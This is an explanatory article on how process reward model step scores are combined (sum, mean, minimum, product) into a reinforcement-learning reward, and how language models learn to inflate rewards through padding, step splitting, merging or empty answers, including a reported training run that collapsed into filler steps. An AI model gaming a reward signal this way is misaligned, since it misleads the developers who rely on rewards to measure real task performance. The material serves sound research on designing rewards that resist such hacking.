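# How step scores are combined into a training reward, and why language models learn to inflate their steps

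## How step scores become a training signal

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution written by a language model. Developers use the scores either to pick the best of several finished answers or to train the language model through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and is updated to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The training maximizes a single total, but a PRM returns one score per step. An aggregation rule combines the scores into one number, for example by adding them, averaging them, multiplying them or keeping only the lowest. The choice of rule determines how a language model can raise its reward by writing differently, and some of the obvious rules reward habits that have little to do with solving the problem, such as writing more steps than the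 solution needs.

### Reasoning chains and their steps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and chooses each one based on those before it. Given a mathematics problem, a model usually writes out its working, called the reasoning chain, before it gives an answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, describe the same solution both as a sequence of tokens and as a shorter sequence of steps. The model outputs the tokens directly, but the division into steps is a convention, so developers need a way to find where one step ends and the next begins.

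The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to use line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. They collected solutions in that layout, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them for one pass, only to teach the format. Other developers have the model number its steps ("Step 1:", "Step 2:") or wrap each step in tags, and the process reward model (PRM) then scores the text between the markers. Sullivan and Koller (2026) report in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that some researchers split text without markers at high-entropy tokens, where the model was least certain what to write next.

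### What a process reward model puts out

For each step, the PRM takes in the question, all the earlier steps and the step itself, and returns a step score. This is usually a probability between 0 and 1 that the step is correct. Doubling the probability and subtracting 1 converts it to the other common scale, which runs from −1 to +1, so 0.9 becomes 0.8, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.2 becomes −0.6. Both scales carry the same information about any single step, but they behave differently when the scores are added up, because a step can lower the total only on the second scale, where a step that is probably wrong has a negative score.

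The meaning of "correct" depends on the labels used to train the PRM. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of these labels, covering 12,000 problems. Their instructions defined a neutral step as one that is reasonable, correct and easy to verify but does not move the solution forward. They counted neutral steps as positive, so their PRM was trained to treat a true but useless remark as a good step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also found that roughly 20% of the labels in this data set are wrong.

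Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic test. A second language model writes several continuations from each step (eight, for the training data), and the step gets a good label if at least one of them reaches the known answer. On 160 steps that the researchers also labelled by hand, a version with four continuations from a larger model matched the hand labels 86% of the time. The test measures whether the solution can still reach the known answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is sound. Padding, meaning steps that contribute nothing, barely changes the chance of reaching the answer, so it should pass this test as easily as it passes the human one.

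One of their examples is a problem about an arithmetic sequence from a Hungarian school-leaving exam. One candidate solution adds up the first six terms wrongly in its second step. Their PRM gave the first step 0.99, the faulty sum 0.53, and a later step that used that sum to get a wrong common difference 0.38. An outcome reward model, which gives each solution a single score, rated this wrong solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73.

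### Ranking answers and training on them

Step scores first proved useful for ranking solutions. In a procedure called best-of-N, a language model writes N solutions to a problem, each solution is scored, and the one with the highest total is submitted. This does not train the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues kept that model fixed and deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study.

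Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which they read as the probability that every step is correct, and compared this with using the minimum step score. They tested both on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with 1,860 solutions to choose from per problem. Choosing the solution with the highest product gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time, and choosing by the minimum gave one 77.6% of the time. When neutral steps were counted as negative instead, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The four results differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product slightly disfavors solutions with more steps, since each extra factor below 1 lowers it. For example, five steps at 0.98 multiply to about 0.90, and ten to about 0.82.

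Math-Shepherd ranked 256 candidate solutions per problem by their lowest step score. It cited Lightman and colleagues, although their own default was the product of the step scores. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains the minimum as judging a solution by its "weakest link", and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still ranks eight candidates that way.

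The small gap in ranking does not imply a small gap in training. In ranking, the candidates are written before their totals are computed, and the totals are never fed back to the model, so a rule that slightly favors long answers can at worst select a longer candidate. In reinforcement learning, the totals are used to update the model that writes the next candidates, so the same slight preference, repeated over thousands of updates, pushes the model toward steadily longer answers. Gao and colleagues found that reward models with strong ranking results may fail to help training or may even damage it.

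Math-Shepherd provides modest early evidence that training on a PRM's scores can make them less useful. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among candidate solutions by PRM score beat a majority vote on MATH, 37.3% to 35.1%. After reinforcement learning with the PRM's scores, the vote did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. The researchers suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved model. The evidence is thin, since the reversal did not appear on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned most of what it could from its scorer.

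### Return, baseline and advantage

Alongside the step scores, training normally uses a success reward, which is 1 if a checker finds that the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The success reward is hard to game, at least in mathematics, but it comes only once per solution and doesn't show where a mistake occurred. Step scores are useful in training because they give feedback on each step.

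Take a small problem. Pens come in packs of 12 at $3 a pack; what do 60 pens cost? A model writes three steps: 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs; 5 × 3 = 15; so the pens cost $15. Suppose the PRM scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the checker adds 1 for the correct answer. (The scores and the baselines here are invented for illustration.)

| Step | Own reward | Return | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
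| 1. Number of packs | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | +0.3 |
| 2. Multiply by price | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| 3. State the answer | 0.8 + 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

The return of a step is its own reward plus every reward that comes after it, so the column fills from the bottom, starting with 1.8, then 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4, then 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3. The baseline is the model's average return from that point, and the advantage is the return minus the baseline. The update makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

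The update discourages step 2, even though the step is correct, belongs to a correct solution and earned a positive score, because the model usually does a little better from that point. A reward's size is meaningful only relative to what was expected. Step 1 has a return of 3.3, but only 0.9 of that is its own, and the rest comes from what the model wrote afterwards.

### The training objective

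Gao and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to maximise in a form that most of the work on step scores shares, give or take the weights:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\;\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \;+\; C \;-\; \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid q)}\;\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, $K$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the success reward. The last term penalizes drift from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of training. It compares the probabilities that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model give to the solution $s$ to question $q$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the step scores and the penalty count, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and the solutions the model writes.

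In their experiments, Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1, the success reward a weight of 5 and the drift penalty a weight of 0.1. If training has made the pen solution ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23, and the solution's total reward is 2.3 + 5 − 0.23 = 7.07. Under these weights, five steps with perfect scores add as much reward as getting the answer right.

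The penalty is included because the step scores are imperfect. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why the optimisation needs a limit. Some recent recipes omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, does so to encourage exploration, though its mathematics training rewards only correct final answers and uses no step scores. The formula adds up the step scores, but other aggregation rules can replace the sum.

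### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms are most often used to turn this objective into updates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in the text, and uses the prediction as the baseline. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, clipping the change to limit how far a single round of updates can move the model. Math-Shepherd trained its models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of every step.

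DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that report. It subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GRPO omits the critic because a critic uses memory and computation and its estimates become unreliable on long texts.

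Basic GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it must be adapted to use step scores. DeepSeekMath pools the step scores of the whole group, subtracts their mean from each score and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of these adjusted scores over its own step and all later ones. Suppose the pooled scores for the pen problem have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The three scores become +1, −2 and 0, and the advantages, summed from the end, are −1 for step 1, −2 for step 2 and 0 for step 3. Training now discourages step 1 as well as step 2, even though step 1 scored well, because step 2's low score counts against it. Because the mean is subtracted, an extra step raises the total only if it scores above the group's average.

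Sullivan and Koller knew of only four papers, including DeepSeekMath, that combine GRPO with step-level rewards. They attributed the limited use of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning to the cost of labels and to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without doing the task.

Step scores offer an unusual opportunity for that. In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides how often a reward arrives, but here the model being trained controls $K$, the number of terms in the sum. The line breaks, step numbers and tags that mark the steps are tokens the model generates, so training updates affect them just as they affect the arithmetic. The model could write its solution to the pen problem in one line and get one score from the PRM, or get four scores by giving the division, a check of the division, a restatement of the price and the multiplication a line each.

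## Sum, mean, minimum and product compared on one solution

For a solution of $K$ steps with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, each a probability between 0 and 1, the totals under the four most common aggregation rules are

$$\text{sum}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad \text{minimum}=\min_k r_k,\qquad \text{product}=\prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

Gao and colleagues use the sum in their training objective. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines the mean and the minimum this way for scoring whole solutions, along with a last-step rule that keeps only the final step's score.

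Lightman and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. This holds if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The scores must also be on the 0-to-1 scale. On the scale from −1 to +1, two steps that are probably wrong, at −0.6 each, would multiply to +0.36. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for PRMs that output arbitrary real numbers. This avoids the sign problem, although the paper's stated reason is consistency with earlier studies.

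On the 0-to-1 scale, the product is never above the minimum, because multiplying the lowest score by numbers no greater than 1 cannot raise it. The minimum is never above the mean, which is never above the sum.

### One solution with one mistake

In a slightly harder version of the pen problem, pens come in packs of 12 at $3 a pack, the shop takes 20% off the bill, and a model must find the cost of 60 pens. It writes four steps: 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs; 5 × 3 = $15; 20% of 15 is $5; 15 − 5 = $10. The third step is wrong because 20% of 15 is 3, so the right answer is $12.

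Suppose the PRM gives the steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85. The last step scores well because its subtraction is right, even though it builds on the earlier mistake. The sum is 3.10, the mean 0.775, the minimum 0.40 and the product 0.291. All the scores in this example are illustrative, not measurements from a trained model.

If the model corrects the mistake and the PRM gives the new third step 0.90, the sum becomes 3.60, the mean 0.900, the minimum 0.85 and the product 0.654. All four scores rise, so all four rules reward the correction, as developers want, but they differ in what else they reward.

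### Four manipulations

The model can change its text in four ways that leave the mistake in place or abandon the problem altogether.

In manipulation A (padding), the model keeps its wrong solution and adds four filler steps, such as "Let us check that we have used all the information", which the PRM scores at 0.95 each. In manipulation B (step splitting), the model cuts the first step into three ("We need 60 pens"; "Each pack holds 12"; "60 ÷ 12 = 5"), which also score 0.95 each. In manipulation C, the model merges steps two to four into one line, "5 × 3 = 15, and 20% off leaves 10", which the PRM scores at 0.70 because most of the text is reasonable. In manipulation D, the model drops the problem and writes one irrelevant line, such as "Percentages are useful in everyday life", which the PRM scores at 0.90.

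| Version | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 | 3.10 | 0.775 | 0.40 | 0.291 |
| Correct the mistake | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 3.60 | 0.900 | 0.85 | 0.654 |
| A. Append four filler steps | original four, then 0.95 four times | 6.90 | 0.863 | 0.40 | 0.237 |
| B. Split step 1 into three | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 | 5.00 | 0.833 | 0.40 | 0.262 |
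| C. Merge steps 2 to 4 | 0.95, 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| D. Write one irrelevant line | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

The sum rises under padding and splitting (A and B), which add steps, and falls under merging and giving up (C and D). Padding and splitting leave the minimum unchanged and lower the product, while merging and giving up raise both. The mean rises under all four manipulations.

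The row for the corrected solution matters as much as the original, because a model in training can move toward either. Under the sum, padding earns 6.90, while correcting the percentage earns only 3.60. Under the product, merging the steps (0.665) beats the correction (0.654), and the irrelevant line beats both. Under the minimum, merging scores below the correction, but the irrelevant line still beats the correction, 0.90 to 0.85. The mean does best on this comparison. All four manipulations raise it, but none beats the correction, and only the irrelevant line ties with it. More filler would change that, since ten filler steps at 0.95 bring the mean of the wrong solution to exactly 0.900, and an eleventh takes it past the corrected one.

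The example depends on a PRM that gives high scores to bad text, and real PRMs do this. Gao and colleagues recorded a score of 0.98 for a step that read only "Understand pattern." *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a trained model that learned a form of B, splitting its work into many shorter steps to collect more reward. For C and D, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues report in *Stop Summation* (2025) that some models put a whole solution into one very long step, while others answered "Thank you." or nothing. They attribute the single long step to an unsuitable baseline and the empty answers to the PRM, which reads from left to right and scores a step without information about whether anything follows it. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues also found that training against a PRM with the minimum rule pushed a model toward minimal text that avoided errors by leaving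 out substance.

A better PRM would help some rules more than others. A perfect PRM would score every correct step 1 and every wrong step 0. The original chain would get 1, 1, 0, 1, for a sum of 3, a mean of 0.75, and a minimum and product of 0. Splitting the first step into three would still raise the sum to 5 and the mean to 0.833, because each piece is correct. The minimum and the product would stay at 0 under splitting, padding and merging. They would be vulnerable only to D, and only if the PRM counted a true but irrelevant remark as correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues treated neutral steps in their labels. So the weaknesses of the minimum and the product come mostly from errors in the PRM, while the sum and the mean can be inflated even when every step is scored correctly. With current PRMs, none of the four rules resists all four manipulations.

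### The exact conditions

The example uses scores that make the differences between the rules easy to see, but the conditions in the table for how each rule responds to a change apply to any scores between 0 and 1. "Current mean" is the solution's mean before the change.

| Change | Sum rises if | Mean rises if | Minimum rises if | Product rises if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step scoring $x$ | $x>0$ | $x>$ current mean | never | never |
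| Delete a step scoring $x$ | never | $x<$ current mean | $x$ is the only lowest score | $x<1$ |
| Split a step scoring $x$ into $j$ pieces | the pieces add up to more than $x$ | the pieces add up to more than $x+(j-1)\times$ current mean | $x$ is the only lowest score and every piece beats it | the pieces multiply to more than $x$ |
| Merge $j$ steps that add up to $s$ into one scoring $m$ | $m>s$ | $m>s-(j-1)\times$ current mean | the merged steps include every lowest score and $m$ beats it | $m>$ the product of the merged scores |
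| Replace everything with one line scoring $x$ | $x>$ the sum | $x>$ current mean | $x>$ the minimum | $x>$ the product |

Padding works so well against the sum because any step that scores above zero adds to it. Even a step that the PRM scores as 88% likely to be worthless adds 0.12. On the −1 to +1 scale, a step must be more likely right than wrong to add anything, but the filler in the example easily meets that condition. On that scale, the original chain sums to 2.20, the padded one to 5.80 and the split one to 4.00.

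Under the mean, a filler step raises the reward only if it scores above the solution's current mean. A filler step scoring 0.95 helps any solution whose mean is below 0.95, and it helps most when mistakes have lowered that mean. As the model adds more filler, the mean approaches the filler's score, so the gain is limited, unlike the gain under the sum.

The table shows how large an error the PRM must make for merging to raise the reward. Steps two to four score 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, which add up to 2.15. No single step can score that high, so merging these three can never raise the sum. Merging raises the mean if the new line scores above 0.60, the minimum if it scores above 0.40, and the product if it scores above 0.306. The 0.70 in the example exceeds all three thresholds. If a stricter PRM gave the merged line 0.35, merging would still raise the product but not the minimum or the mean.

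The minimum and the product resist B when the model splits a good step, but both can rise if it splits the bad step and the mistake becomes harder for the PRM to detect once the surrounding text is broken up. Suppose the line "20% of 15 is $5" becomes three short lines that each score 0.75. The minimum rises from 0.40 to 0.75, and the product rises from 0.291 to 0.307 because the three new scores multiply to 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 they replace. If one fragment still scores 0.40 and the others score below 1, the minimum does not change and the product falls.

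*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) works out the conditions for deleting a step and illustrates them with a chain that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The product of these scores is 0.4536. Deleting the third step raises it to 0.6480, a 43% increase, whether or not the argument needed that step.

These conditions assume that the remaining scores don't change, but they may. A PRM scores each step in light of the earlier ones, so a gap in the argument can lower later scores. In the corrected pen solution, deleting "5 × 3 = $15" removes a factor of 0.90 but leaves the 15 in "20% of 15" unexplained. If the PRM then lowers that step's score from 0.90 to 0.80, the product falls from 0.654 to 0.646, so the deletion lowers the reward. Scores may also shift with padding and merging, since a PRM may score filler lower after the first few lines.

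Zheng found some evidence that PRMs can detect missing steps. He deleted needed or redundant steps from solutions and rescored the shortened versions. Deleting a needed step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one, for all seven PRMs and both sets of mathematics problems. The comparison matched steps from different questions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of this result.

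### The product as a charge per step

Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into a sum:

$$\ln\prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln r_k,\qquad \ln r_k\le 0 .$$

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so every step lowers this sum unless the PRM scores it 1. A higher product has a higher logarithm, so the sum and the product rank solutions identically. For the original chain, the terms are −0.051, −0.105, −0.916 and −0.163, and the total is −1.235. The wrong step accounts for about three quarters of the total.

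The log form is convenient in training because, unlike the product itself, it gives each step its own reward. The chapter on reasoning models in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a step's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, and a solution's process reward as the sum of its step rewards. The total is therefore the logarithm of the product, so a training setup can add up its step rewards, as the sum rule does, and still have the incentives of the product. Bista also warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

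The product penalizes the wrong step as intended, with a penalty about eighteen times that of the first step. But it also penalizes correct steps. A correct step scored 0.95 has a penalty of 0.051, the negative natural log of its score. A correct solution to a hard problem that needs 25 such steps therefore has a total penalty of 1.282, slightly more than the four-step solution with the mistake. The long, correct solution gets a product of 0.277, while the short, wrong one gets 0.291.

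A solution with no steps has the highest possible total, zero, and anything the model writes can only lower it. The model therefore has an incentive to stop early again. If it ends the corrected pen solution after the second step, its penalty is 0.157 instead of 0.425, even though it has not answered the question. A success reward can make finishing worthwhile, but only on problems that the model has a fair chance of solving. On a problem beyond its ability, the penalty per step is the only incentive left.

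Dividing the log total by the number of steps removes the penalty for length. Converted back from logarithms, the result is the geometric mean, which is the $K$-th root of the product. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, ranks solutions by it. The geometric mean of the original chain is 0.734. Manipulations A to D raise it to 0.835, 0.800, 0.815 and 0.900, and they all raise the ordinary mean too. As with the ordinary mean, adding a step raises the geometric mean if the step scores above the current mean, and deleting a step raises it if the step scored below. Normalizing for length therefore weakens the product's incentive to delete steps, but it also allows padding to raise the score, which the product does not.

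Zheng tested how often deleting a step changes which solution a PRM ranks first. He took pools of 32 solutions per problem, deleted one step from a solution, rescored it, put it into the pool in place of another candidate and checked whether the top-ranked solution changed. In all 14 combinations of PRM and problem set, the top choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was small for the most modern PRM, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model. On 397 problems from GSM8K, its top choice changed 12 times under the product and 7 times under the geometric mean, which is too close to rule out chance. Zheng states that these results are about ranking and does not claim that a model in training would learn to shorten its reasoning.

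### Why a rule that ranks well can train badly

Later comparisons mostly agree with Lightman and colleagues that the choice of rule makes little difference to ranking. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean, and finds the mean slightly ahead and the maximum poor, but keeps the minimum on the "weakest link" argument. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports average accuracies of 40.7% for the last-step rule and 40.6% for the product when a small language model chooses among eight of its own answers. In Zheng's data on the Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean each picked a solution with the right answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On 500 MATH problems, the product did so for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. The two rules picked different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems, but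 in most of these cases both solutions were right or both were wrong.

The larger differences come from what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the product and the minimum suit PRMs whose scores give the probability that each step is correct. Some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, learn instead from whether continuations of a step reach the right answer, so their scores estimate future success. Each later score already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying the scores penalizes the same doubtful step several times. For these PRMs, the last step's score did significantly better than the product or the minimum, while for PRMs trained on human labels the trend was reversed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had found the same pattern.

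These comparisons use solutions from a model that has not been trained against the rule, and the rules mostly agree on such solutions. On the pen problem, for example, all four ranked the corrected solution above the wrong one. When all the candidates have the same number of steps, the sum gives the same ranking as the mean, and the product gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. The rules differ on cases such as a solution with forty filler steps or one that consists of "Thank you.", which training produces but ranking tests rarely include.

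Ranking also uses only the order of the totals, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 4. A training update depends on the size of the lead, and it assigns credit to each step through its return. Under the sum, the filler in manipulation A raises the credit of every earlier step. In the original solution, the wrong third step has a return of 1.25, which is its own 0.40 plus the 0.85 that follows. Appending four filler steps raises that return to 5.05. If the usual return from that point is 1.25, the wrong step now has an advantage of +3.80, and the update makes the model more likely to write "20% of 15 is $5" again.

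Researchers typically rank solutions by their minimum step score, then train with a return that sums the scores. Cheng and colleagues trace the failures of PRMs in training to this mismatch. The minimum stays within the range of a single step score however long the solution is, while the sum over $K$ steps can reach $K$. Their PRM picked the right answer to 62.6% of MATH problems from 1,024 candidates, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote, yet training on its scores with summed returns collapsed within the first 25 updates.

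## Step inflation under summed rewards

Step inflation is a model's learned habit of writing more steps than a problem needs because extra steps raise its reward. Solutions also get longer for other reasons, so length alone is weak evidence of step inflation. To establish it, a researcher has to show that the number of steps grew during training, that the extra steps did not help the model reach the answer, and that solutions earned more reward with them than without them.

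The extra steps take three forms. Contentless steps, such as a line that reads only "Step done.", do not help solve the problem. Repeated steps copy something the solution already contains. Split steps come from cutting one step into several smaller ones that each earn a score. A better PRM could give contentless and repeated steps lower scores, but lower scores for split steps would be unjustified, because each piece is correct and the solution needs it.

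Gao and colleagues measured how empty and repeated steps change the summed reward, without training a model. They started from a correct three-step solution to a school problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. They added many lines such as "Step done." and "Step end." to one copy, and repeated the middle step several times in another. When they summed the step scores, both altered copies got a far higher total than the original.

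### Other reasons for longer answers

Preference reward models, which developers train on human choices between whole answers, often tend to give longer answers higher scores. A scorer that judged length fairly would remove this length bias, but summed step scores reward extra steps even when every score is right, as the perfect PRM in the pen example showed. Length bias also favors more text, whereas a language model can split a step by adding little more than a line break and a number.

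Reasoning may also grow longer because length helps. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), who train small models to answer questions about charts in *Chart-RVR*, note that longer reasoning usually improves results until models overthink and make things up. They therefore give a fixed bonus for any length between two thresholds. Under a success reward alone, extra text earns nothing directly. Training reinforces it only if it makes a correct answer more likely, so accuracy should rise along with length.

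The training algorithm can lengthen answers too. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a length-inflation bias in GRPO that a later variant removes. The usual GRPO formula divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token of a short one. Because this happens without any PRM, a rising token count is weak evidence of step inflation unless someone has also looked at the steps and the rewards.

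### The 2024 training run

The clearest case of step inflation comes from Gao and colleagues. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter model, on questions from the MathInstruct collection. Their PRM was the same size. They labelled its training data with Math-Shepherd's automatic test, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the solutions and the continuations.

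In the relevant run, they added the PRM's raw score for every step to the success reward. For comparison, they trained the same model on the success reward alone, and on that reward plus a single score for the whole solution from an outcome reward model. The table gives greedy accuracy (the model always writes its most probable next token) and sampled accuracy (it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities) on the MATH test set.

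| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward + one score per solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success reward + summed step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |

The last row shows the model after one epoch (one pass through the training questions), while the other trained models had five. Gao and colleagues report this early result because accuracy fell further in later epochs. Summing the step scores more than halved the starting model's greedy accuracy in that one epoch, even though the training reward still included the success reward.

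The third row serves as a control because the outcome reward model was also a learned, imperfect scorer. With it, accuracy, answer length and step count stayed about where they were with the success reward alone. With the summed step scores, both length and step count rose sharply. A learned scorer in the reward is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The likely remaining explanation is that the summed reward grows with every step, although the two scorers also differ in what they learned to judge.

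Gao and colleagues show one output from the damaged model, which was asked for the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The output opens with five headings: understand the pattern, find the known numbers, establish a formula, plug the numbers in, solve. None of the five contains a number or a formula, but the PRM scored them from 0.98 down to 0.93, for a total of 4.78. Later steps shrink to an emoji or single words such as "ready" and "nothing", with scores between 0.12 and 0.20.

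The whole output earned a return of 146.42. Each step scores at most 1 and a correct answer adds at most 5, so if the return is a plain sum, the model wrote at least 142 steps.

### The break-even point

This run gives each step score a weight of 1 and the success reward a weight of 5. Five filler steps scoring 0.9 each add 4.5 to the reward, and six add 5.4. A wrong solution padded with six of them therefore earns more than an otherwise identical solution with the right answer. Even steps as bad as "ready", which scores 0.12, add up to more than 5 once there are 42 of them.

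That comparison overstates the success reward, because it treats the correct answer as certain. After training on the success reward alone, the model solved about 31% of the MATH test problems. If it solves training problems at the same rate, the success reward averages about 1.5, which is less than the 1.8 from two filler steps at 0.9 each. A filler step at 0.9 raises the expected total reward as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 18 percentage points.

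A larger success reward raises the number of filler steps needed to outweigh a correct answer, but enough filler can still outweigh it. At a weight of 50, it would take 56 filler steps, and the damaged model wrote far more than that. A model can also solve the problem, pad the solution and collect both rewards, so a larger success reward encourages correct answers but does not discourage padding.

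Accuracy fell even though a padded correct answer would have earned the most reward, and the run does not separate the possible causes. The printed sample suggests that the model had replaced calculation with vague headings, which safely earn high scores because they contain nothing to get wrong. Noise probably contributed too. Ten extra filler steps at 0.9 add 9 to the reward, while a right answer earns only 5 more than a wrong one, so the updates mostly taught the model about length. Long outputs may also have hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

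### Why one more step pays

The argument that summed rewards cause step inflation has three premises. Step scores are mostly positive; the model decides when to stop; and the return adds the scores up. If all three hold, then one more step always pays. The conclusion also assumes that the extra step costs nothing elsewhere, which is not quite true under the training objective. If the model adds a step with score $x$, the expected total changes by

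$$\Delta = \alpha x - w\,d - \beta \ln \rho .$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the training objective, and $w$ is the weight on the success reward. The extra step lowers the chance of a correct answer by $d$, and the trained model is $\rho$ times as likely as the reference model to produce it. With Gao and colleagues' weights, $\Delta = x - 5d - 0.1\ln\rho$. Adding the step increases the training objective whenever $\Delta$ is positive.

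Step scores on a 0-to-1 scale cannot be negative, so adding a step never lowers the summed reward. The PRM in the 2024 run gave an emoji 0.20. On a scale from −1 to +1, the same emoji would score −0.60, so the end of the printed output would have lowered the model's return. The opening headings would still have scored between 0.86 and 0.96 each. Changing the scale would force the model to write more plausible filler, which it had already shown it could do.

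Lambert describes PRMs with three labels instead of two, where a correct step scores +1, a neutral one 0 and an incorrect one −1. A true but useless remark earns nothing if the PRM puts all its probability on neutral. If it puts 70% on neutral, 25% on correct and 5% on incorrect, the remark's average score is still +0.20. On the logarithmic scale that Bista uses, no score is above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total and the incentive turns toward stopping early.

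Gao and colleagues also tried adjusting the scores as DeepSeekMath does, so that a below-average step lowers the total reward, but this only delayed the damage. Greedy accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs, close to the result for the success reward alone, then dropped sharply from the third epoch and was 12.36% after the fifth. A likely reason is that filler like "Understand pattern." scores well above average.

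The model decides when to stop, and PPO makes stopping less attractive as the model pads more often. Suppose a model has finished its solution and can either stop or add a filler step that scores 0.9, after which it faces the same choice again. If it adds a step with probability $q$ each time, its expected further reward is $0.9q/(1-q)$. A well-trained critic will use this as the baseline, so stopping, which earns no further reward, compares worse as $q$ grows.

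| Chance of adding a step | Baseline | Advantage of stopping | Advantage of adding a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| 90% | 8.1 | −8.1 | +0.9 |

Step inflation persists even after the critic learns to predict filler. The baseline then lowers the advantage of stopping, and an added step keeps its advantage of 0.9 at every stage.

A limit on output length caps the total reward, but the cap is usually far too high to help. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and a filler step takes five, the model can write 200 filler steps, which total 180 if each scores 0.9. A limit tight enough to allow fewer than six filler steps would leave no room for the reasoning.

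A length penalty can instead push a model to use fewer steps. *ExpRL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on process rewards with a length penalty. The starting model divided its answers into several steps, but after training many answers had one step marker or none. Step counts stayed much more varied in a second run without the penalty, so *ExpRL* attributes the drop to the penalty. However, the second run started from a different version of the model, so the comparison does not completely isolate the penalty's effect.

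Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes $n$ steps later by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A filler step after the final answer still adds a positive reward, however small. A filler step before the answer adds its own score $x$ but delays the rest of the solution, which reduces the return by $(1-\gamma)V$, where $V$ is the value of the rest. The last step of the corrected pen solution scores 0.85 and brings the success reward of 5, so $V$ there is 5.85. A filler step scoring 0.9 just before it would lower the return only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.85. At that rate, the first step of a ten-step solution gets only 22% of the credit for the correct answer, which defeats much of the purpose of training on long solutions.

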